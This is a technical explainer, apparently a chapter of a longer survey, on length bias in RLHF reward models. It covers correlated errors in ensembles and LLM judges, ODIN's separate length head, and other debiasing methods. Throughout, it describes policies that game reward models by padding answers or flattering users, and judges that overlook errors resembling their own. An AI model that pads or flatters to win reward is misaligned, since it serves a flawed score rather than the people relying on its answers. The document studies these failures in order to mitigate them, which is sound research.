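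The second audit used maths problems with known answers and tried all 31 possible ensembles of the five models. On average, the full ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The rule for combining scores made no detectable difference. Out of 120 test problems with 32 candidate answers each, taking the mean score gave a correct answer for 12, and the minimum and the uncertainty penalty each gave one for 13. The test was weak, though, because the model writing the answers got only 3% of them right.

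Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that assumes only that scores fall within a known range, not that they follow a bell curve. With their 80 pairs of answers, it ruled out nothing in any of the 855 settings they tried. They estimate that a useful version would need about 100,000 pairs. Neither audit measured answer length, so the results support the general account of shared errors but don't show how much of the shared error came from length.

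### Models from different developers

Evidence on language models in general suggests that building an ensemble from models that different companies trained on different data reduces shared errors less than one would expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Sharing a developer raised agreement on Helm by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this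 agreement, since two models that both gave the right answer would then be counted as making the same error.

A third test by Kim and colleagues is closer to what a reward model does. Twenty language models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the team compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, all twenty together would be worth about 1.5 independent raters. (The human ratings are a single noisy anchor, so the true correlation may be lower.)

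The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 130 models agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared only models from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

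Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of that correlation reflects real quality, but between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after they controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A reward model built on a language model similar to the policy's could likewise overlook the very mistakes that the policy tends to make.

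*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on questions with 100 human labels each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6. On preference pairs, the task closest to reward modelling, the nine were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, only about 0.02% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong.

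The limit also applies to larger panels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 on the same three language tasks that Kohli used.

Studies differ on how much it helps to combine models from different families. In Kohli's panel, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, found a wider gap, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Even so, the 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, so the correlation of 0.8 in the example above is plausible.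 Some of that correlation must come from events that nobody could have predicted, which would make all three models wrong at once.

These studies counted wrong answers and bad forecasts, so they don't show whether reward models from different developers share a length bias. There is some evidence that they need not. The older reward model that Fein and colleagues tested gave padded solutions higher scores, while several newer ones gave them lower scores. An ensemble of old and new models would therefore disagree about whether padding should raise or lower the score, which is the kind of disagreement the cautious rules need. However, the newer models probably penalise padding because their developers had already noticed the problem. The older model would also be a weak member, since it did no better than chance at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones of ordinary length.

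### An error that anyone can count

Length bias is an unusual shared error because length can be measured directly from the text. In the substitution above, $h$ could be any function, but for length bias it is a known count multiplied by an unknown rate, so only the rate has to be estimated. A few other biases can also be measured from the text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measures a preference for many paragraphs by counting blank lines, and preferences for enthusiasm and emphasis by counting exclamation marks and the symbols that mark bold text.

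The scores of the five invented reward models show that they add 1.0 point per unit on average, but not how much of that bonus is deserved. Only outside evidence can show whether a reader would add 0 or 0.6, so the developer has to get that evidence or simply decide on a rate. *Wrong Together* (2026) used outside evidence in a different setting, where several language models simulated people's answers to questions in different countries. The simulators shared 58% of the variance in their errors. The study estimated the bias on each question from seven countries with known answers and subtracted it from the predictions for other countries, which lowered the average error from 0.194 to 0.129. Subtracting a bias estimated from unrelated questions raised the error to 0.246.

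Once someone has decided that extra length is worth nothing, they can correct the five reward models by subtracting 1.0 point per unit of length from every score. The remaining bonuses are −0.2, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, which average zero, so the policy gains nothing from padding even under the plain mean. If nobody has identified a shared error, nobody knows what to measure and subtract.

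## A reward model with separate heads for length and quality

To subtract a length bonus from finished scores, someone has to choose the rate. Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland instead had the reward model work out its own length bonus during training, in a part of the network that they could then discard. They described the method in *ODIN*, published in February 2024. (Odin is the Norse god who gave up an eye for wisdom.)

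### Two heads and three losses

An ordinary reward model gets its score by applying one row of weights to the embedding $e(x,y)$, its numerical representation of the prompt and answer. ODIN has two rows of weights and therefore gives two scores:

$$r^Q(x,y) = W_Q\,e(x,y), \qquad r^L(x,y) = W_L\,e(x,y).$$

The reward model has two heads, the first for quality and the second for length. They share the rest of the network, so the extra head adds almost no computation.

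Training uses ordinary preference pairs. The ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum of the two heads:

$$L^R = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y^+) + r^L(x,y^+) - r^Q(x,y^-) - r^L(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

If raters chose an answer partly because it was long, the length head can account for that part of the choice, and the quality head doesn't have to. But swapping the two heads would leave this loss unchanged, so something else has to decide which head does what. That is the job of the length loss,

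$$L^L = \big|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r^L, \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across the minibatch, the group of examples that one training step processes together. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head has no correlation with length and the length head has a correlation of 1. Chen and colleagues used batches of 128 and gathered the scores from all their processors, so that the correlation covered the whole batch. Even so, a score unrelated to length would typically show a correlation of about 0.09 in either direction by chance, and they didn't expect perfect separation.

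The third loss concerns the weights themselves:

$$L^O = \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|.$$

It is zero when the two rows of weights are at right angles, which means the heads use different directions in $e(x,y)$. Their scores can still be correlated. Suppose the first number in $e$ counts the examples in an answer and the second tracks its length. If one head uses only the first number and the other uses only the second, their weights are at right angles, but their scores still rise together if longer answers contain more examples.

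The total loss is

$$L^R + \lambda_L\big[L^L(y^+) + L^L(y^-)\big] + \lambda_O L^O,$$

and Chen and colleagues set both $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_O$ to 1 without much tuning.

If every weight in $W_Q$ were zero, the quality head would score every answer 0, which would meet the requirements of no correlation with length and a dot product of zero without measuring quality. The length head could then do all the ranking, but once the developers dropped it, every answer would earn the same reward and the policy would have nothing to learn from. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues applied weight normalisation to both rows before calculating the scores and losses. Weight normalisation handles a row's direction separately from its size, so the row doesn't become zero as its weights shrink.

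Here are invented scores for three answers to one question.

| Answer | Quality head | Length head | Sum, used to train the reward model | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| The same answer, padded | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Long, with a useful example | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

With both heads, the padded answer scores 1.1 points higher than the short one, which corresponds to a predicted 75% chance that raters would choose it. Without the length head, it scores 0.4 points lower. The answer with the useful example scores highest either way, so the policy can still increase its reward by writing more if the quality head has learned to give higher scores for useful additions.

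The method needs a measurement of any feature it is meant to separate from quality. For length, that measurement is the token count. The quality head learns everything else that predicts the raters' choices, including unmeasured biases.

### Comparing policies at equal length

Chen and colleagues used Vicuna-7B, a chatbot fine-tuned from Llama 2, as the SFT model and as the starting point for every reward model. They took 22,065 preference examples for reward modelling and 7,494 prompts for policy training from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked.

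They trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm with no value network. ReMax takes the reward of a sampled answer and subtracts the reward of the answer the policy produces by always choosing its most likely next token.

GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts. It saw each pair in both orders, and an answer had to win at least once and do no worse than tie the other time to count as the winner. The win score is

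$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{prompts}},$$

so 120 wins, 90 losses and 90 ties would give 60. The instructions asked GPT-4 to consider the "level of details", among other things, which probably encouraged it to favour longer answers. For this reason the team plotted win score against mean length and compared the best score that each method reached at a given length.

The team tuned the baselines extensively. The search space for PPO alone had 324 combinations of learning rate, KL coefficient, batch settings and clipping thresholds, though they didn't finish all of them. A stronger KL penalty held length down but also lowered the win score. Tighter limits on each PPO update improved the best scores by around 2.5 points, but a difference of that size between two single runs with 300 prompts could easily be chance. Reward clipping, which limits scores to between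 $-c$ and $c$, helped at some thresholds, but a tight threshold stopped ReMax from learning much. They found no simple rule for choosing all these settings together.

They also tuned the length penalty that Singhal and colleagues had tried, replacing its changing coefficient with a constant $\alpha$:

$$\hat r(x,y) - \alpha\,\ell(y).$$

This raised the best win scores at a given length, but by less than ODIN did. At mean lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN beat the ordinary reward model under both PPO and ReMax, even when the ordinary model was used with reward clipping and length penalties. Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens. ODIN's lead is more convincing because the baselines had more runs, and taking the best of many runs favors the method with the most runs.

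Chen and colleagues argue that ODIN outperforms the penalty because a penalty per token can only cancel a linear relationship between score and length, whereas ODIN's scores also had almost no rank correlation with length. A simpler reason may also be that a penalty adjusts the scores of a reward model that has already used length to fit the preference pairs. ODIN's quality head is trained with length already accounted for, so it may learn features that an ordinary reward model would not.

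Eight college students judged some of the same policies. They compared answers from the best ODIN policies and the best length-penalty policies at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, using 60 prompts at each length. They preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths, by a margin that widened as the answers got longer. In one example from the paper, a user asked for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy replied in 18 tokens that the statement is wrong and the answer is 8. The length-penalty policy made the same correction but used 69 tokens, because it added remarks about basic maths and an offer of further help.

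Scores on four standard benchmarks hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the ODIN policies scored about 34.6%, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary reward model's policies and 32.7% for Vicuna. The paper says ODIN's policies did better at every length, but they were slightly behind on two of the four benchmarks at 260 tokens.

### The preference for longer answers that remained

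The next table shows how the reward models did on held-out preference pairs. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of all possible pairs of answers in which the longer answer scores higher, minus the share in which the shorter one does.

| Reward model | Kendall's τ with length | Accuracy | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.422 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two heads, no orthogonality loss | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
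| Two heads, all losses | 0.008 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When trained with all the losses, the quality head had a Pearson correlation with length of −0.03, and accuracy fell by less than a point. But the quality head was still wrong more often than right on pairs where raters had chosen the shorter answer, and still far more accurate on pairs where they had chosen the longer one.

The chosen answer was the longer one in 66% of the test pairs. When comparing two answers to the same prompt, the single head therefore favoured the longer one about 78% of the time (0.66 × 86.8% + 0.34 × 60.7%), and the quality head did so about 73% of the time. When the comparison included answers to different prompts, as the correlations appear to, the quality head scored the longer answer higher only about half the time.

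Both can be true because of the free constant in the Bradley-Terry loss. As written in the paper, the total loss uses one correlation across the chosen answers in a batch and another across the rejected ones, and neither compares the two answers in a pair. In the following invented batch of three pairs, the quality head adds 1 point for every 50 tokens and uses no other information about the answers.

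| Prompt | Rejected answer | Chosen answer | Constant for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 tokens, score 3 | 100 tokens, score 4 | +2 |
| B | 150 tokens, score 4 | 200 tokens, score 5 | +1 |
| C | 250 tokens, score 3 | 300 tokens, score 4 | −2 |

The correlation between length and score is zero among both the three chosen answers and the three rejected ones. The head passes this test by adding a lower constant to the scores for prompts with long answers, which doesn't affect the ranking loss because the constant cancels within each pair. The constant also cancels in ReMax, which compares answers to the same prompt, so a policy trained on these scores would gain a point for every 50 tokens it added.

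ODIN's actual quality head must be less crude than this, because its policies won at equal length. But some reward for length could have survived in the same way. That would also explain why the accuracy hardly fell, since the head could still use length to compare the responses within a pair. Chen and colleagues instead take the small drop as a sign that the quality head made better use of the content, and they may be right.

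### If the longer answers were better

The quality head might also have favoured longer answers because they were better. Volunteers wrote the answers in OpenAssistant, and those who took more care probably wrote more.

The gap in accuracy can't settle this, because even a perfect judge of quality could produce a similar one. Suppose the longer answer is better in 75% of pairs, and raters choose the worse answer 20% of the time, regardless of length. They would then choose the longer answer in 65% of pairs, close to the real figure. A judge that always recognised the better answer would agree with the raters in 92% of the pairs where they chose the longer one and in 57% of the others. That gap of 35 points is nearly as large as the quality head's 37, and it arises because the raters are wrong more often when they choose the shorter answer.

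The quality head favoured longer answers more often than the raters did, at 73% against 66%, but this doesn't prove much either. If all we knew about each pair was that the longer answer had a 66% chance of winning, the best guess would be the longer answer every time. Telling the two explanations apart would require a test with outside information about quality, such as the correct and padded maths solutions that Fein and colleagues used.

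If longer answers are better on average, a score with no correlation to length has to leave out some real quality. Say that quality rises by 0.5 points for every 100 extra words in typical answers. The head can reach zero correlation only by subtracting those 0.5 points again. It then scores a typical long answer no higher than a typical short one, and an answer earns extra reward only for being better than usual for its length. How much this costs depends on the correlation $\rho$ between true quality and length. When the relationship is a straight line, the best possible score with no length correlation still correlates with true quality at

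$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

This is 0.95 for $\rho = 0.3$, so little is lost, but it falls to 0.80 for $\rho = 0.6$. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* raises the same doubt about its own method, which also aims for zero correlation, because people often want thorough answers and sometimes ask for long ones.

One could close the loophole in ODIN's loss by measuring each answer's score and length relative to the average of its pair before calculating the correlation. But that would force the head to ignore length within pairs, even when the longer answer was better. Measuring the correlation separately among chosen and rejected answers lets the head score the longer answer higher in such pairs.

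An experiment on flattery suggests that the choice matters. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, built a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the chosen answer 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. They penalised reward models for scoring answers with and without the phrase differently. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. Applying the penalty across all answers lowered this to 63%, and applying it separately to chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 20%. The phrase was more common in correct answers, so equalising scores overall would have meant marking correct answers down. Wang and colleagues also tried both versions on length and found that each beat an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. They stress that a score can be independent of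 length and still change when someone lengthens an answer, so independence is necessary for an unbiased reward but doesn't guarantee one.

### Scores on the policy's own answers

A correlation also depends on which answers go into it. Imagine a quality head that gives 2 points to an empty answer, 0 to one of 200 tokens and 2 to one of 400, with scores changing linearly in between. If the test answers are spread evenly from 0 to 400 tokens, the correlation between length and score is zero by any of the usual measures. But a policy that starts at 220 tokens gains a point for every 100 tokens it adds.

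Lamparth and colleagues define a reward's reliance on length as the coefficient of length in the best linear fit to its scores. They note that this coefficient depends on the set of answers as well as the reward. A correction that brings it to zero on the answers used to estimate it can therefore leave it far from zero on the answers that the trained policy writes.

Correcting for length can even strengthen the correlation between score and length on new answers. Fein and colleagues used a linear probe to estimate how several reward models represented length and to subtract its effect. On a benchmark that the probe hadn't been fitted to, the pooled rank correlation between score and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for one Llama-based reward model and barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.31, for one built on Qwen. The probe is a different technique from ODIN's, but both depend on a correction learned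 from one set of answers carrying over to another.

Chen and colleagues measured the length of their policies' answers, which is better evidence than a correlation on preference pairs. Some of the ODIN policies averaged 260 tokens, 40 more than Vicuna, so dropping the length head didn't hold length constant in every run. Judging by the win scores, those answers seem to have been better than equally long answers from the other policies.

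### ODIN as a baseline in later papers

Other groups have since run ODIN as a baseline for their own methods and got weaker results. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* tested it in 2025 on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, with 30,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations. The reward models either picked the best of eight answers or relabelled 8,000 pairs for DPO. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, corrected for the judge's length bias, with mean token counts in brackets. The last row is the paper's own method, which fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward.

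| Reward model | Best of eight, Qwen | Best of eight, Gemma | DPO, Qwen | DPO, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% (148) | 62.9% (179) | 58.6% (254) | 57.4% (267) |
| Length penalty | 69.2% (144) | 62.7% (158) | 57.7% (227) | 57.8% (250) |
| ODIN | 71.4% (115) | 63.5% (168) | 58.9% (244) | 58.0% (214) |
| Fitted curve | 72.6% (125) | 66.7% (123) | 62.2% (174) | 59.5% (189) |

ODIN shortened the answers in all four settings and never lowered the win rate, but only the first gain was larger than one point. According to the paper, ODIN mostly shifted best-of-eight selection from long answers to medium ones.

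Its accuracy figures show that ODIN still preferred longer answers, as in the original study. Raters chose the longer answer in 58% of these test pairs. By the same arithmetic as before, ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 63% of pairs with either base model. The ordinary reward model did so in 65% of pairs with Qwen, only slightly more than ODIN, and in 69% with Gemma.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the worst result in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs, and evaluated each method after one pass through the data.

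| Reward used in PPO | Length-controlled win rate against the SFT model | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50% | 899 |
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Averaged weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Squeezed between 0 and 1 | 70.8% | 1,207 |

"Averaged weights" means one reward model made by averaging the weights of several others. The last row is Fu and colleagues' own method, which they compared with seven others, including ODIN. Only the methods in the last three rows beat the SFT model on this measure.

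The ODIN policy's answers were four times as long as the SFT model's and almost never better. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, it got 1.4 and the SFT model got 4.6. The policy had broken down, so the length of its answers is weak evidence of how much the quality head still rewarded length. Fu and colleagues attribute such failures to unbounded rewards, which make PPO's value network hard to train, and ODIN does not bound its rewards. The run still shows that a policy can learn to write far longer answers when it is trained against a reward model whose length head has been removed.

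The two studies also selected policies differently. Chen and colleagues searched many settings and several checkpoints per run for the best policies at each length, while Fu and colleagues took one checkpoint at a fixed point in training. ODIN may therefore be able to produce a good policy but still give little protection to a developer who trains for too long. Each later paper also promoted a rival method, so its authors had less reason to tune ODIN carefully.

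### Separate heads in an ensemble

Separate heads address an error that somebody has measured, and averaging reduces errors that the ensemble members don't share, so the two should complement each other. Nobody appears to have tested the two combined. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) used ODIN and five-member ensembles with all three combination rules as competing baselines, and *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) did the same with ODIN and an averaged ensemble in an experiment on length.

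The combination would be cheap for anyone who already had an ensemble, since each member needs only one more row of weights. In the notation of the previous section, the shared error $c$ would split into a length bonus and a remainder:

$$r_j = q + b\,\ell + c' + u_j.$$

Each member's length head would remove some of $b\,\ell$, and averaging the members would shrink their private errors $u_j$. Neither would reduce $c'$, the shared errors that nobody has measured.

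Averaging the quality heads would mostly cancel their remaining length bias if random seeds made some reward length slightly too much and others slightly too little. It would preserve the bias if all the heads kept a length bonus through the loophole in the loss. The quality heads built on Vicuna, Qwen and Gemma all scored the longer answer higher more often than the raters preferred it, which is weak evidence that their remaining biases would be in the same direction.

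The cautious rules could now push the policy towards answers that are too short. Subtracting 1.0 point per unit of length from the five invented reward models in the previous section left them with bonuses of −0.2, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1 per unit. With each extra unit, the minimum falls by 0.2 points and the mean minus one standard deviation falls by about 0.11, so under either rule the shorter of two answers of equal quality would score higher.

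## Other ways to take length out of the reward

ODIN trains one head to track token counts and uses linear correlation to keep length out of the other. Other methods do without token counts, fit a curve instead of a line, or correct a finished reward model without retraining it. These methods rest on different assumptions about how length affects the reward.

### A small model that absorbs the bias

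In October 2023, four months before ODIN appeared, Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together so that they could throw one away. The main expert started from a language model with 7 billion parameters. The bias-only expert started from BLOOMZ, a smaller model with 560 million, and its job was to account for the part of the raters' choices that came from length. The team combined the two as a product of experts:

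$$\hat r(x,y) = \mathrm{Softmax}\big(\log r_\phi(x,y) + \log r_\psi(x,y)\big),$$

where $r_\phi$ is the output of the main expert and $r_\psi$ that of the bias-only expert. For a pair of answers, one can read each output as the probability that an answer is the better one. The formula multiplies the two experts' probabilities for each answer and rescales the products to add up to 1.

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. If both experts give the longer answer a probability of 70%, the products are 0.49 for the longer answer and 0.09 for the shorter one, which makes the combined probability of the longer answer 84%. Training pushes this down because it is too high. The combination matches the raters if the bias-only expert stays at 70% and the main expert falls to 50%, which means it has no preference. But it would match them just as well if the main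 expert stayed at 70% and the bias-only expert fell to 50%.

Shen and colleagues therefore tried to make sure the small model learned length first. They gave it a higher learning rate, because small models that learn fast tend to find simple, coarse patterns. They also added random noise to the numbers that represent each token, which obscures a text's meaning but doesn't change its length. During PPO they used only the main expert.

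The two models form an ensemble, but they have different jobs, and the team wanted the small one to be biased. The method doesn't require anyone to measure length. It only assumes that length is easier to learn than quality, so the small model might also learn other simple biases that nobody has thought of. For the same reason, it might learn simple signs of real quality, which the main expert would then undervalue.

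There is some evidence of that risk. When the team varied the size of the experts, the bias-only expert's accuracy on preference pairs stayed within a percentage point of the main expert's. At 7.1 billion parameters it reached 66.7%, well above the roughly 58% that always picking the longer answer would get on data from the same collection. At 560 million it reached 56.4%, which length alone could explain, so keeping this expert small was probably a good idea.

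The main expert reduced the growth in length. Answers from a policy based on Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, grew from 513 to 689 characters with an ordinary reward model, but only to 586 with the main expert. (The paper doesn't give the unit, but it is presumably characters, because answers were limited to 512 tokens.) Answers from policies based on two other models grew by 35 characters or fewer with the ordinary reward model, and the main expert removed about half of that growth too. As a check, the team trained an Alpaca policy on the bias-only expert alone. Its answers reached 684 characters, so this expert rewarded length about as much as the ordinary reward model did.

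Human judges preferred the main expert's policy to ordinary PPO 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and GPT-4 preferred it 59.6% of the time. Both kinds of judge tend to favour longer answers, so these wins for shorter answers are good evidence that the answers are better, though the human judges saw only a limited number of them.

The rank correlation between score and length changed less than the policies did. It fell from 0.18 to 0.14 for the Alpaca-based reward model and from 0.26 to 0.24 for the LLaMA-based one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces length bias but may not remove it.

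### Curves instead of straight lines

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, from May 2025, describes FiMi-RM, the fitted-curve method in the comparison with ODIN above. Its developers start by training an ordinary reward model with its length bias intact. They then train a small second network $f$, which receives only the length $\ell$ of an answer and learns to predict the reward model's score $r$. Its loss is

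$$L_{\text{fit}} = -\,\big|\rho\big(r, f(\ell)\big)\big|,$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across a batch. In the last stage they retrain the reward model with the loss

$$L_{\text{debias}} = \big|\rho\big(r, f(\ell)\big)\big| + L(r),$$

which adds the usual Bradley-Terry loss $L(r)$. The two networks take turns, eight training steps each. The small one looks for whatever pattern of length remains in the scores, and the reward model learns to get rid of it.

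The Pearson correlation normally detects only straight-line relationships, but here it can also detect others because $f$ can take almost any shape. The function of length that correlates best with the score is the average score at each length, $m(\ell) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \ell]$. Its covariance with the score equals its own variance, so the covariance is zero only if the average score is the same at every length. The quality head with V-shaped scores in the previous section would fail this test, because a well-fitted $f$ would take the same V shape and correlate perfectly with its scores.

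The small network's curves were indeed bent. Up to about 100 tokens, the score rose almost in proportion to length. Beyond that it flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token fits such a curve badly. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 2 points per 100 tokens is right for an answer of 100 tokens, but it takes 8 points from an answer of 400 tokens, which gained only 2 from its length. With a smaller penalty, lengthening a short answer would still raise its score.

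FiMi-RM changed the comparison within pairs much more than ODIN did. With Gemma as the base model, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 66.4% on pairs where raters had chosen the shorter answer, but fell from 80.9% to 69.1% on the other pairs. By the previous section's arithmetic, the corrected reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 54% of pairs with Gemma and 57% with Qwen, compared with about 63% for ODIN. The raters chose the longer answer in 58%. FiMi-RM may therefore have overcorrected slightly with Gemma, although its overall accuracy with that model rose by about one percentage point.

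Policies trained on its labels with DPO also improved on MT-Bench, from an average score of 4.44 to 4.82 with Qwen and from 3.53 to 3.99 with Gemma. The team didn't test it with PPO, because PPO takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings.

Zeyu Huang, Zihan Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, also correct for a curve but don't retrain anything. They take a set of answers that the reward model has already scored and estimate the average score at each length with a locally weighted fit, which statisticians call LOESS. To find the value at length $\ell_0$, one fits a straight line to the nearby answers,

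$$(\hat a, \hat b) = \arg\min_{a,\,b}\; \sum_i w_i\,\big(r_i - a - b\,(\ell_i - \ell_0)\big)^2,$$

with weights $w_i$ that shrink as $\ell_i$ gets further from $\ell_0$. The line's height at $\ell_0$, which is $\hat a$, is the estimated payment for an answer of that length, and the correction subtracts it from the score. *Bias Fitting* classes this as a linear method, while Lamparth and colleagues call it non-linear. Each local fit is a straight line, but the lines tilt differently at different lengths and together trace a curve.

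Subtracting a curve takes little compute and works on any reward model whose scores one can collect, but it doesn't change the reward model. If the model learned to reward length instead of something more useful, the subtraction can't add what it failed to learn.

### A direction for padding

Fein and colleagues (March 2026) made their correction inside the reward model, between the embedding and the score. They assumed that padding an answer moves its embedding in roughly the same direction whatever the question. To find that direction, they used their maths problems, each with a concise correct solution and a padded one. They averaged the embeddings of each kind, took the difference and scaled it to length 1:

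$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{padded}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\big\lVert \bar h_{\text{padded}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}} \big\rVert}, \qquad h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

The second formula removes the component of an embedding $h$ along the probe vector $p$, and the reward model then scores what is left.

With the usual scoring layer, which takes a weighted sum $w^{\top}h$, the corrected score is

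$$w^{\top}h_{\text{null}} = w^{\top}h - (w^{\top}p)(p^{\top}h).$$

Here $p^{\top}h$ measures how far an answer lies in the direction of padding, and $w^{\top}p$ is the change in reward per unit in that direction. The correction removes a bonus for padding if $w^{\top}p$ is positive and a penalty if it is negative. The developer doesn't need to know beforehand which one the reward model has, but would have to choose the sign and size of a length penalty.

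Removing $p$ gives the average padded solution and the average concise solution used to build the probe exactly the same score, because they differ only along $p$. For other answers, this is true only to the extent that the assumption holds. Some reward models encode the same bias along several directions, so removing one leaves part of the bias in place. The direction can also carry useful information. When Fein and colleagues tried the same technique on a preference for agreeing with the user, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or doing some other damage.

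A few other methods work without describing how length and reward are related. Earlier sections covered two of them, the extra training pairs of *RRM* (September 2024) and the causal regularisation penalty that Wang and colleagues add during training (January 2025). *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026) works on a finished reward model, as the probe does, but adjusts individual neurons linked to a bias instead of removing a whole direction.

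The table compares the main methods by what they take for granted.

| Method | Assumption about length | What it needs besides preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | A straight-line correlation captures it | Token counts |
| Product of experts | A small, noisy model learns it before anything else | A second reward model |
| FiMi-RM | The average score follows some curve in length | Token counts |
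| Local fit | The same, and subtracting the curve is enough | Token counts and a set of scored answers |
| Probe | Padding moves every embedding in one direction | Padded and concise versions of correct answers |

### Length in recent reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. One was an older model built on DeBERTa. Three came from Skywork, which trained them with the same pipeline on different base models, and one came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). One of the Skywork models led RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, and the other newer models scored close to it.

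The percentages in the maths columns show how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. The last two columns give the pooled rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench2.

| Reward model | Concise | Padded | Padded, after probe | Correlation | After probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 0.465 | 0.496 |
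| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.267 | 0.305 |

The old and new models have large, opposite biases. Padding the correct solution raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 34 points and lowered the accuracy of all four newer models. The Ai2 model's accuracy fell the most, by 25 points, to not much better than chance.

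An ensemble of the four newer models would therefore have a shared error too, but in the opposite direction. All four penalise padding, even though they come from two developers and three of them have different base models. Averaging their scores would preserve the penalty, and worst-case scoring would tend to follow whichever member penalised padding most. An ensemble built to stop answers from growing longer could therefore prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

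The probe closed most of the gap for four of the five models. For the fifth, the Skywork model built on Llama, accuracy on padded solutions rose by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed for the newer models.

On the general benchmark, the probe slightly raised the correlation for all four newer models, including the two mentioned in the previous section. The increase was statistically significant only for the Ai2 model. (For the Skywork model built on Llama, the paper gives 0.305 after the correction with a confidence interval of 0.256 to 0.298, so one of those figures must be wrong.)

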